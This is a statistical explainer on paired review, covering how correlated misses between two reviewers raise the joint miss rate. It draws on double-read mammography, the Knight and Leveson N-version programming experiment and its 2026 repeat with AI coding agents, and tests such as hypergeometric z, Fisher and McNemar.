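# Pairing two reviewers to catch errors: how to combine their verdicts and test whether they fail independently

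## What does it mean for two reviewers to be independent?

Paired review means giving the same item to two reviewers so that one may catch an error the other misses. A reviewer may be a person, an AI model or a procedure such as a test suite. The item may be an answer, a program, a scan or anything else with a right and a wrong verdict. Suppose reviewers A and B each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, B misses 10% of the errors that A missed, so 1% of errors get past both.

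Software engineers rely on this reasoning when they both test a program and run static analysis on it, which examines the code without executing it. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give the everyday example of asking a colleague to check a long calculation, on the assumption that the colleague will make mistakes in different places. In breast screening, two readers commonly look at each mammogram. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* covers 401,682 women in England whose scans were all read twice, although Italy's new guidelines no longer ask for two radiologists on every scan, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention*. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) write in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that language models checking other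 models are now a default tool of AI oversight. They grade benchmarks, filter training data and monitor deployed systems. People check AI too, and Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters to find out how well they do it.

### The two-by-two table

A reviewer can fail by not flagging a real error (a miss) or by flagging an item with nothing wrong (a false alarm). A joint failure occurs when both reviewers are wrong about the same item. A joint failure on a real error is a joint miss, which paired review exists to prevent.

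Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 real errors and each misses 100. Each error belongs in one of four cells, depending on which reviewers caught it. The plain numbers below are for a pair whose misses are independent, and those in brackets are for a pair whose misses overlap more.

| | B catches the error | B misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches the error | 810 (846) | 90 (54) | 900 |
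| A misses it | 90 (54) | 10 (46) | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The totals are the same in both cases, so scoring A and B separately cannot show whether the pair lets 10 errors through or 46.

Phi condenses the four cells into one number. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient, applied to two records of right and wrong, and Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, write it in terms of the cell counts. Multiply the two cells where the reviewers had the same result, subtract the product of the other two, and divide by the square root of the four totals multiplied together. For the bracketed numbers:

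phi = (846 × 46 − 54 × 54) / √(900 × 100 × 900 × 100) = 36,000 / 90,000 = 0.4

For the plain numbers, the numerator is 810 × 10 − 90 × 90 = 0. A phi of 1 means the two reviewers fail on exactly the same items, and a negative phi means they tend to fail on different ones. With yes-or-no records like these, phi is zero exactly when the failures are statistically independent, meaning that the joint failure rate equals the product of the two separate rates.

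### From phi to the joint miss rate

Call A's miss rate p and B's miss rate q. Write 1 for each miss and 0 for each catch. The covariance of the two records is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The product is 1 only when both reviewers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate, and the covariance is therefore the joint miss rate minus pq. Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no record with rate p is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

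joint miss rate = pq + phi × √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

If each reviewer misses 10% of errors, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + phi × 0.09. With a phi of 0.4, 4.6% of errors escape both reviewers, compared with 1% if the reviewers were independent. Even a phi of 0.11, which most fields would consider negligible, doubles the joint miss rate.

Correlation between two reviewers' misses raises their joint miss rate by a larger factor when the reviewers are good. If each misses only 1% of errors and they fail independently, one error in 10,000 escapes both. A phi of 0.4 between their misses makes that rate about forty times higher. If each misses 40%, the same phi raises the joint miss rate only from 16% to 25.6%.

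A phi of 0.4 is close to what two studies measured. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average of 0.391 across pairs of AI judges, with individual pairs ranging from 0.161 to 0.603. Shi and colleagues found 0.41 between people and models. Both figures cover all kinds of wrong answers. Gorbett and colleagues looked only at false claims, where accepting the claim amounts to a miss. In one comparison of models' text answers, they found a correlation of 0.25, which would still raise the 1% to 3.25%.

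The joint miss rate cannot exceed the lower of the two reviewers' miss rates, because any error both miss is one the better reviewer missed. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of error rates of 10% and 5%. The joint rate is 0.5% if the reviewers are independent but can reach 5%, ten times as high, with no change in either reviewer's accuracy. Unequal miss rates also keep phi below 1. For this pair the highest possible value is about 0.69, reached when the weaker reviewer misses everything the better one misses, so a phi that looks moderate may already be at its maximum.

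### The added catch rate

Anyone deciding whether to pay for a second reviewer mostly wants to know what share of the first reviewer's misses the second will catch. That share is the added catch rate:

added catch rate = 1 − (joint miss rate / first reviewer's miss rate)

If the reviewers are independent, the added catch rate equals the second reviewer's ordinary catch rate, which is 90% in the example. In the bracketed table, A misses 100 errors and B catches 54 of them, so the added catch rate is only 54%, even though B still catches 90% of errors overall. When both reviewers have the same miss rate p, the formula simplifies to (1 − p)(1 − phi). *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* notes the same effect in medical testing, where the second of two positively dependent tests detects fewer of the cases the first one missed.

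*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case, using records of patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. Ten had cancer. The first test found nine of them and the repeat missed the tenth, so repeating the test found no additional cancers. Yet phi among the cancer patients was 0.667, not 1, because the repeat also missed a cancer that the first test had found. Given those unequal miss rates, 0.667 was the highest value phi could take. Ten cancers are far too few to settle how useful a repeat is (the confidence interval for the pair's catch rate runs from 60% to 98%), but they show that phi alone is a poor guide to how much a second reviewer adds.

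*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) used far more data, from 99,013 Dutch mammograms. The first radiologist's recalls led to 616 cancers being found. The second radiologist added 82, along with 530 false alarms. The added catch rate also depends on how many cancers both radiologists missed, which is harder to count. Six were found because the technician who took the scan was suspicious, and 162 surfaced before the next screening round. If all of these were joint misses, the second radiologist caught 82 of the 250 cancers the first one missed, or about a third. But some of the 162 may not have been visible on the scan. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) cites reviews in which radiologists, looking back, could see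 20–25% of such cancers on the earlier mammogram. If the same share holds for the Dutch cancers, the added catch rate is roughly two-thirds.

So the answer is between a third and two-thirds, and almost all of that uncertainty comes from the cell of the table that is hardest to fill. Martiniussen and colleagues report that 23% of the cancers found at screening in Norway had been flagged by only one of the two radiologists. This is good evidence that second readings find cancers, but the 23% is not an added catch rate because it leaves out the cancers that neither radiologist flagged. Within two years, 735 women whose scans both radiologists had passed as normal were diagnosed with cancer.

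Shi and colleagues report figures that allow a similar calculation for people checking AI. Committees of three people, working without AI help, were right on 62.5% of all items but on only 36.7% of the items that the AI model Sonnet got wrong. If the committees and Sonnet had failed independently, the two percentages would have been about equal.

### What independence is not

Two reviewers can miss the same errors even when they work separately, though people often take separate work to mean independence. The term has several uses, which concern what reviewers have seen or what interests they have, and none of them settles whether the reviewers' misses coincide. Coolen and colleagues call double reading "independent" when the second radiologist *knows* the first one's opinion, and "blinded" when the second radiologist does not. Martiniussen and colleagues use "independent" for two radiologists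 who each score the scan separately, then discuss it if either is suspicious. Auditors' professional codes treat independence as freedom from compromising interests and relationships, as Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) point out in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* An AI auditor could satisfy such a code and still run on the same underlying model as the system it audits.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to infer that voters are statistically independent because they do not influence one another. Voters share evidence, concepts and methods, and sometimes a hot or noisy room, any of which can lead several of them to the same error. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, imagine jurors who see more good in a defendant when the sun is out. These jurors' mistakes could be correlated even if they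 never spoke to one another. *Independence Revisited* argues that the absence of direct interaction between voters is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence.

Independent reviewers can still agree most of the time, because competent reviewers are usually right. In the example, the independent pair have the same result on 820 of the 1,000 errors and the correlated pair on 892, so an agreement rate above 80% is no sign of a problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann make the same point about juries. Competent jurors all tend to find a guilty defendant guilty, so their verdicts are bound to be correlated. An argument for the wisdom of groups instead requires independence in *being correct*.

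Frequent disagreement may only mean that the reviewers are bad. Two reviewers who decide by tossing coins fail independently, but they disagree on half of all errors and both miss another quarter. Kuncheva and Whitaker therefore measure disagreement, the share of items on which exactly one reviewer is right, separately from double fault, the share on which both are wrong. Swapping right and wrong throughout the independent table leaves disagreement at 18% and phi at zero, but raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 81%.

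### Why misses and false alarms need separate tables

The table above contains only real errors. Items without errors need a separate table, in which the failures are false alarms, because shared failures have opposite effects in the two tables. If a team acts whenever either reviewer raises a flag, shared misses are harmful because nobody flags the error, while shared false alarms are helpful because two mistaken flags on the same item lead to one needless investigation rather than two.

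Fanshawe and colleagues calculate this for the bowel-cancer test, which on its first use caught 90% of cancers and raised false alarms for 9.9% of the patients without cancer. If a repeat failed independently, at least one of the two tests would catch 99.0% of cancers and raise false alarms for 18.9% of the other patients. With a phi of 0.5 in both tables, those figures would be 94.5% and 14.4%. The effects of overlap reverse when a team acts only if both reviewers flag an item, because overlapping misses then increase the share of errors caught and overlapping false alarms increase the share of false alarms.

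Pooling the two tables can also produce a correlation between reviewers who fail independently. Suppose half of 1,000 items contain an error, and two reviewers each miss 40% of the errors, independently of each other, and never raise a false alarm. Each is wrong on 200 items and both are wrong on 80, where independence across the whole batch would predict 40. The pooled phi is 0.25 only because both reviewers find errors harder to judge than sound items. If one of them instead caught every error but wrongly flagged 40% of the sound items, the pooled phi would be −0.25, which is just as misleading.

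Failures like these are conditionally independent, meaning that on any one item, or within a group of items of the same kind, A's failure doesn't change B's chance of failing. Over a mixed batch the failures can still be correlated, because a miss by A is evidence that the item was hard (in the terms of Littlewood and colleagues, that its "difficulty function" is high), and B is also more likely to miss hard items.

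## Why do reviewers who never talk still miss the same errors?

Two reviewers who have never met can still miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for almost everyone to catch. Much of the evidence comes from N-version programming, a technique for making critical software more reliable. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. Voting helps only if the versions fail on different inputs. Engineers were already relying on that assumption when Knight and Leveson tested it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and railway signals around Gothenburg turned red whenever two programs disagreed.

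### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each program reads simulated radar echoes and checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It combines the answers into a decision. In this experiment, the programs are the reviewers and each set of echoes is an item they review.

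The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, but they could consult any reference books. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have filtered the same mistakes out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million more random tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million tests. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference.

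Six programs never failed, and the other 21 were right on more than 99% of tests. The average was about 700 failures per million tests. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) estimates from the published failure rates that two or more programs would have failed together on 127 tests if they failed independently, but they actually did so on 1,255.

Knight and Leveson used a z-statistic to measure how many standard deviations separated the actual number of coincidences from the expected number. The expected number was about 127, with a standard deviation of about 11. They got a z of 100.51, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

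The count of 1,255 understates the overlap because a test that eight programs failed counts the same as one that two failed. At least three programs failed on 704 of these tests, and eight failed on two of them. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, we would expect less than one test in the million to have three or more failures.

Taking the same class does not explain this, because all the common faults that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed on all of those and 613 others, so the Irvine program would have caught none of the Virginia program's failures. Other pairs did much better: of the 90 cross-university pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 54 never failed on the same test.

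### The mistakes behind the failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles where the specification called for comparing the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the comparison function all the students had to use rounded them further. As a result, the four programs gave wrong answers in borderline cases.

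Another shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points. The angle is 0 degrees if the other two points lie in the same direction and 180 degrees if they lie in opposite directions, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, because it interacted differently with the rest of each program. The first program failed all 37 tests that the second failed.

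Two reviewers can make the same mistake and still fail on different items. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times. Conversely, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) found apparently different errors that made programs fail on the same inputs, which suggests that some special cases cause trouble in several parts of a solution at once. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, which examined 20 programs from another experiment, reached the same conclusion. Counting the items two reviewers both get wrong is therefore better than listing the mistakes they tend to make.

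### What the critics said

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson eventually quoted the objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis conjectured that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs entered the experiment. The critics called the programming casual and the 200 tests inadequate. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that these programs were more reliable than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They also cited a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. A plausible reason is that testers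 overlook the same special cases as programmers.

The critics had run their own experiment, in which six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. But the critics had counted faults rather than coincident failures, and had not tested for independence. Their 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, while Knight and Leveson's was short because it left the choice of algorithm to the programmer.

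Another objection was that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if most of its programs make *similar* errors. If they fail in different ways, there is no majority, and the operator knows something is wrong. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no output when one is needed has also failed, and that voting separately on each output left their results unchanged. The objection doesn't apply to reviewers who only say whether an item contains an error, because two wrong verdicts on the same item are always identical.

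The best answer to the critics came from a NASA-led project that collected 20 programs from four universities and ran them on 921,000 inputs. The group that analysed the failures included one of the critics, John Kelly, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. So the result does not depend on how Knight and Leveson ran their classes, but it still rests on small programs by university programmers. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had used and said that other problems might give different results.

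### Why unequal difficulty is enough

Programmers can make the same errors without any hidden contact between them. Eckhardt and Lee showed this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), a year before the journal paper appeared. Their argument applies to any reviewers and needs only the difficulty function, which they called the intensity of coincident errors.

For each error x, let θ(x) be the probability that a reviewer drawn at random from a large population of reviewers of the same kind misses it. The miss rate p of a randomly drawn reviewer is the average of θ(x) over all errors.

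Now draw two reviewers separately and show both of them the same error. Neither draw affects the other, so for this particular error the probability that both miss it is θ(x) × θ(x). This is the most separation that anyone could ask for, as the two reviewers are conditionally independent on every single error. To get the joint miss rate over all errors, average the squares:

joint miss rate = average of θ(x)²

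The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging gives

joint miss rate = p² + variance of θ

If the two reviewers failed independently, they would both miss an error with probability p². The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for every error. So reviewers drawn separately from one population fail independently overall only if all errors are equally hard for that population. Otherwise they miss more errors together than independence predicts.

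Suppose half the errors are easy, with a 2% chance that a given reviewer misses them, and half are hard, with an 18% chance. Each reviewer misses 10% overall. Both reviewers miss 0.04% of the easy errors and 3.24% of the hard ones, which averages to 1.64%. If their misses were independent across all errors, they would both miss 1%. The difference of 0.64 percentage points is the variance of θ, the chance that a reviewer misses a given error.

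Looking only at the errors that A missed gives the same result. Nine in ten of them are hard, because A misses hard errors nine times as often as easy ones. B misses 18% of hard errors and 2% of easy ones, so B misses 0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 2% = 16.4% of the errors that A missed, compared with 10% of errors in general. B's added catch rate, the share of A's misses that B catches, is therefore 83.6% instead of 90%. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives landing in severe wind shear as an example of a hard case for flight-control programs.

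Phi in this example is 0.07, far below the 0.4 that studies of AI judges and of human-AI pairs have measured. Unequal difficulty can produce a phi of 0.4, but the inequality has to be much greater. With an overall miss rate of 10%, phi would reach 0.4 if reviewers missed about 46% of the hardest fifth or so of errors and none of the others.

The students' reports fit this explanation. Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem were most difficult and found the answers "surprisingly similar".

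Eckhardt and Lee also worked out how unequal difficulty affects larger groups. In one hypothetical population, 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. Reaching that rate actually takes seventeen programs. On inputs that most of the population gets wrong, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

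All of this describes the average over many possible pairs. A particular pair may do better or worse, and two programs that never fail together do better than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee compare such a pair to getting two heads in two tosses, which doesn't show that a coin is biased. The joint miss rate also depends on which errors turn up. The two reviewers in the example would both miss 3.24% of the errors in a hard batch and 0.04% in an easy one, even if neither reviewer changed.

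### Pairing reviewers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee drew both reviewers from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the two to come from different populations, such as programmers who use different methods. Each kind of reviewer then has its own difficulty function, and the joint miss rate is the average of their product:

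joint miss rate = average of θA(x)θB(x) = pq + covariance of θA and θB

Here p and q are the two miss rates. The covariance is positive if the same errors tend to be hard for both kinds of reviewer, and negative if errors that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

A pair can miss fewer errors than it would if the two reviewers failed independently. With the same two halves as before, this happens if B finds A's hard half easy and A's easy half hard. In each half, one reviewer then misses 2% of errors and the other misses 18%, so both miss 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.36%. Each reviewer still misses 10% of errors overall, but the joint miss rate is about a third of the 1% that independence would give, and the added catch rate rises to 96.4%.

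It is unclear whether anyone can find such a pair in practice. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) write that negative covariance may turn out to be little more than a mathematical curiosity. Littlewood and Miller had estimated the correlation between difficulty functions from two data sets. It was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in an experiment with seeded errors, but Littlewood, Popov and Strigini call the negative case contrived.

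A mixed pair can be worthwhile even if the covariance isn't negative. If two kinds of reviewer have the same miss rate and their difficulty functions vary equally, a mixed pair does at least as well on average as two reviewers of the same kind, and strictly better unless the two difficulty functions are identical. But a reviewer who differs from A can still be too weak to be a better partner than a second reviewer like A. Suppose B misses 40% of the errors that A finds easy and 20% of those that A finds hard. B's weaknesses are the opposite of A's, but together they miss 2.2% of errors, compared with 1.64% for two reviewers like A.

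### What a failed test of independence leaves open

Knight and Leveson's calculation assumed that each program had the same probability of failing on every test. Eckhardt and Lee's result means that this assumption would be false for almost any realistic problem, even if the programmers worked completely separately. A z of 100 shows beyond doubt that the programs did not fail independently, but it doesn't show why.

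Several causes can produce the same table of joint failures. Suppose every error is equally hard, but the two reviewers share an office that is noisy half the time. Each misses 18% of errors when it is noisy and 2% when it is quiet. Their joint miss rate is again 1.64%, but the cause is now the office rather than the errors. Littlewood describes a model of this kind for machinery. If one of two identical emergency pumps fails to start, conditions are probably bad for pumps, so the other is more likely to fail too. A quieter office would help these two reviewers, but not a pair whose errors differ in difficulty.

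Difficulty doesn't fully explain shared misses either, because the difficulty function θ(x) depends on who is reviewing. An error may be hard to catch because the problem itself is hard, or because every reviewer took a course that skipped the topic. Littlewood and colleagues note that changing how a team develops its programs changes the difficulty function. But Brilliant and colleagues thought that *minor* changes to the programmers' working conditions would do little to prevent correlated failures.

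Knight and Leveson also suggested that testing, rather than the programmers, might explain the shared faults. Compilers and tests may be good at catching one person's slips but bad at catching common misconceptions. If so, the faults left in finished programs will be mostly shared, even if programmers make many unique mistakes while writing them.

The specification may also have caused shared errors, since all 27 programs were written from it. Knight and Leveson thought it had not, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. They attributed the cosine fault to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and the 180-degree fault to a poor grasp of geometry. The Shape of Code notes that people often blame shared specifications for shared mistakes, but its author knows of no published study that tests the idea.

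### The same experiment with AI agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, language models that can write, run and correct code (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used 23 models in five agent systems and asked each model to write the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. The models included versions of Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen, and newer models have since overtaken them.

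In a million further tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more failed on 429 tests, against 115 expected under independence, for a z of 29.2. The other 21 programs each failed at least once, which happens to be the same number as in 1986. (Ron and colleagues write that 24 of the 1986 programs had failures, but the original table shows 21.)

The overlap was much worse than in 1986, even though the excess was less than fourfold, compared with tenfold then. The published counts fit one arrangement exactly: 18 of the 21 failing programs failed on the same 419 tests, two others failed together on ten other tests, and one failed alone. The count of coincident failures doesn't show this, because a test that 18 programs failed adds the same amount to it as a test that two failed.

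Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle can be much larger than the one whose diameter is the longest side, which also contains all three points.

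Using a different vendor's agent or a different programming language helped surprisingly little. Phi has no value when one of the programs never fails, so Ron and colleagues could calculate it for only 210 pairs. Both programs failed on exactly the same tests in 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent system (65%), compared with 87 of the 158 pairs from different systems (55%) and 81 of the 146 pairs written in different languages (55%). OpenAI's Codex was the exception, as none of its 11 accepted programs failed. A Codex program would have been an excellent second reviewer for any of the others, but because it was better at the task rather than because it had different weaknesses.

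Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification. Their evidence supports this for a smaller group of failures, in which some Gemini programs measured an angle in the opposite direction from the reference program. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not under the rounding that the specification requires. This fault closely resembles the cosine fault, which Knight and Leveson blamed on the programmers. The circle mistake is harder to blame on the specification, because the condition is whether the points fit inside a circle, and the programs calculated the wrong circle. Models with overlapping training data may have learned the same shortcut, but the experiment was not designed to test that.

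The table compares the two experiments, with failures per million tests. A three-program vote fails when at least two of the programs fail. The 1986 voting average, the voting averages under independence and the last row are calculated from the published counts.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
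| Same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a vote of three | 37 | 131 |
| Same, if failures were independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Share of one program's failures that a second gets right | 98% | 85% |

Voting helped on average in both experiments, even though the programs did not fail independently. The agents' programs were more reliable than the students' individually but less reliable in a vote of three, because voting reduced average failures about nineteenfold for the students' programs and only threefold for the agents'. However, Littlewood and colleagues note that some votes of three in the 1986 data were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

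When Ron and colleagues had AI-written programs vote, most of the benefit came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all the failures. Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which they present as strong evidence that it is useful. Without the bad program, the other 47 average 173 failures, and a vote of three among them averages about 123. Voting gave no protection against the circle mistake when two of the three programs shared it.

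## How do you test for independence when the right answers are known?

You can test whether two reviewers fail independently by planting known errors (seeded errors) in a batch of items, having each reviewer judge the batch without seeing the other's verdicts, and counting the errors that both miss. You then compare that count with the count you would expect from two independent reviewers with the same miss rates.

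The example is the correlated pair from the first table. Of 1,000 seeded errors, A and B each miss 100, including 46 that both miss.

### Counting the joint misses

Treat A's 100 misses as fixed. If B's misses have nothing to do with A's, they are like 100 balls drawn blindly from a bag of 1,000 in which 100 are red. The number of red balls drawn follows the hypergeometric distribution. If A misses a of N errors and B misses b of them, then

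expected joint misses = ab / N

variance = ab(N − a)(N − b) / (N²(N − 1))

The expected number here is 10 and the variance is 8.11, which makes the standard deviation 2.85. The actual number is 36 higher than expected, so z = 36 / 2.85 = 12.6. A z above 1.64 is enough to reject independence at the 5% level in a one-sided test, which looks only for too much overlap. (Knight and Leveson's z of 100 came from a similar comparison across 27 programs at once.)

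A small overlap can produce a large z. For two reviewers, z is exactly phi × √(N − 1), so it grows with the number of errors even if the reviewers stay the same. With 100,000 seeded errors, a phi of 0.01 gives a z of 3.2 but raises this pair's joint miss rate only from 1% to 1.09%.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used the hypergeometric z to compare programs that twelve AI models had written for 224 contest problems. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than independence predicts, and the average z was 2.04. That average is high for only ten ordinary tests per problem, since z then cannot exceed 3 even if two programs fail on exactly the same tests. It corresponds to a phi of roughly 0.7.

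On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the average z rose to 3.39, which Nogueira and colleagues interpret as stronger correlation. But there were about twice as many edge-case tests, which alone would raise z to about 3.0 at the same phi, so most of the increase may come from the number of tests.

### Small counts

The z-score relies on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when the expected counts are small. A common rule is that all four expected counts should be at least 5, which *Analysis of 2x2 contingency tables* (Lydersen, 2018) attributes to Cochran. If any count is lower, Fisher's exact test is safer because it adds up the hypergeometric probabilities directly.

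Suppose there are only 20 seeded errors, of which reviewer A misses four and B misses five, with three missed by both. If they fail independently, the expected number of joint misses is one. There are 4,845 ways to choose which four errors A misses. In 150 of them, exactly three are among B's five, and in another five, all four are. The probability of at least three joint misses is therefore 155 / 4,845, or 3.2%. The normal approximation gives 0.6%, about a fifth of the exact value, so it overstates the evidence against independence.

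Fisher's test has the opposite weakness of being too cautious, because the number of joint misses has to be a whole number. Two joint misses would have given a p-value of 25%, so a test at the 5% level rejects independence only if there are three or more. When the reviewers really are independent, that happens 3.2% of the time, so the false-alarm rate is below the permitted 5%. Lydersen's remedy is the mid-p value, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and is 1.7% here. Mid-p tests can exceed the stated false-alarm rate, but seldom by much.

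### McNemar's test answers another question

Many people reach for McNemar's test when they see two sets of right-or-wrong results on the same items. It tests whether the two reviewers have the same *miss rate*, and it ignores the errors that both catch or both miss. If A alone misses b errors and B alone misses c, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

McNemar's test gives z = 0 for both the correlated pair, where b and c are both 54, and the independent pair with the same miss rates, where b and c are both 90. The test therefore can't distinguish a pair that lets 46 errors through from one that lets 10 through.

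McNemar's test can also give a highly significant result for reviewers who fail independently. If A misses 100 of 1,000 errors, B misses 60 and both miss the same 6, the overlap is exactly what independence predicts. A alone misses 94 and B alone misses 54, so z is 3.3, which shows only that B is the better reviewer.

The same confusion can arise with tests that shuffle data. *Measured or Real?* (2026) describes a test that swaps the models' scores within each item. Swapping A's and B's results on the same error makes the two equally good on average but doesn't change which errors both missed. A test of independence has to move a reviewer's misses from one error to another.

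McNemar's test can help choose between two possible partners for A, as long as it includes only the errors that A missed. Suppose B catches 54 of A's 100 misses and C catches 66. If they both catch 44 of the same errors, B alone catches 10 and C alone catches 22, which gives a z of 2.1 in favour of C. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the mid-p version for this test too. In 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs of observations, its false-alarm rate never exceeded the intended 5%, and it had much more power than the traditional exact version.

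### Measuring the overlap

Once a test has shown that the overlap isn't chance, it is more useful to measure how large the overlap is. The table gives five measures for the example. The last column shows what happens to each one if one reviewer misses 5% of errors, the other misses 20%, and the weaker reviewer misses everything the better one misses.

| Measure | Example | 95% interval | If independent | Greatest overlap, 5% and 20% |
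|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint miss rate | 4.6% | 3.5% to 6.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Added catch rate | 54% | 44% to 63% | 90% | 0% or 75% |
| Phi | 0.40 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Odds ratio | 13.3 | 8.3 to 21.6 | 1 | infinite |

With p as the lower miss rate and q as the higher one, the ceiling on phi is

highest phi = √(p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)))

If the reviewers miss 5% and 20% of errors, the maximum phi is √(0.04 / 0.19) = 0.46. Phi is the same whichever reviewer goes second, but at this maximum the weaker reviewer would catch none of the better one's misses, while the better reviewer would catch 75% of the weaker one's.

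The odds ratio has no such ceiling. In the example, B misses 46 of the errors that A missed and catches 54, so B's odds of a miss are 46 to 54. Among the errors that A caught, they are 54 to 846. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or 13.3. Kuncheva and Whitaker also discuss Yule's Q, which rescales the odds ratio to run from −1 to 1. For this pair, Q is 0.86 while phi is 0.40, so a reported "correlation" is hard to interpret without its formula.

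Neither a pair's phi nor its odds ratio can be assumed to stay the same under other conditions. Suppose both reviewers improve until each misses only 1% of errors. B then catches 59% of A's misses if phi stays at 0.4, but 89% if the odds ratio stays at 13.3. The original table gives no reason to prefer either assumption, so the pair needs a new test.

Cohen's kappa compares how often two reviewers have the same result with how often they would by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied it to records of right and wrong answers under the name error consistency, to find out whether image-recognition models and people fail on the same pictures. In the example, A and B have the same result on 89.2% of errors, and independence predicts 82%. Kappa is the excess as a share of the largest possible excess:

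kappa = (0.892 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.4

Kappa equals phi when the miss rates are equal. When they differ, kappa's maximum is lower than phi's. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa for equally accurate reviewers as a rate of copying. A kappa of 0.4 is what one would see if B copied A's result on 40% of errors and judged the rest independently, though it doesn't imply that any copying took place. B would then miss 40% of A's misses by copying and a tenth of the remaining 60% by chance, for a total of 46%.

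When reviewers choose among several answers, error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure, CAPA, that distinguishes these from identical wrong answers. The distinction doesn't arise when reviewers only decide whether to flag an error.

### How precise are these figures?

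The joint miss rate (46 out of 1,000) and the added catch rate (54 out of 100) are proportions, so standard formulas give their confidence intervals. The interval for the added catch rate is wide because the rate is calculated from only A's 100 misses. Adding seeded errors that A easily catches would not narrow it.

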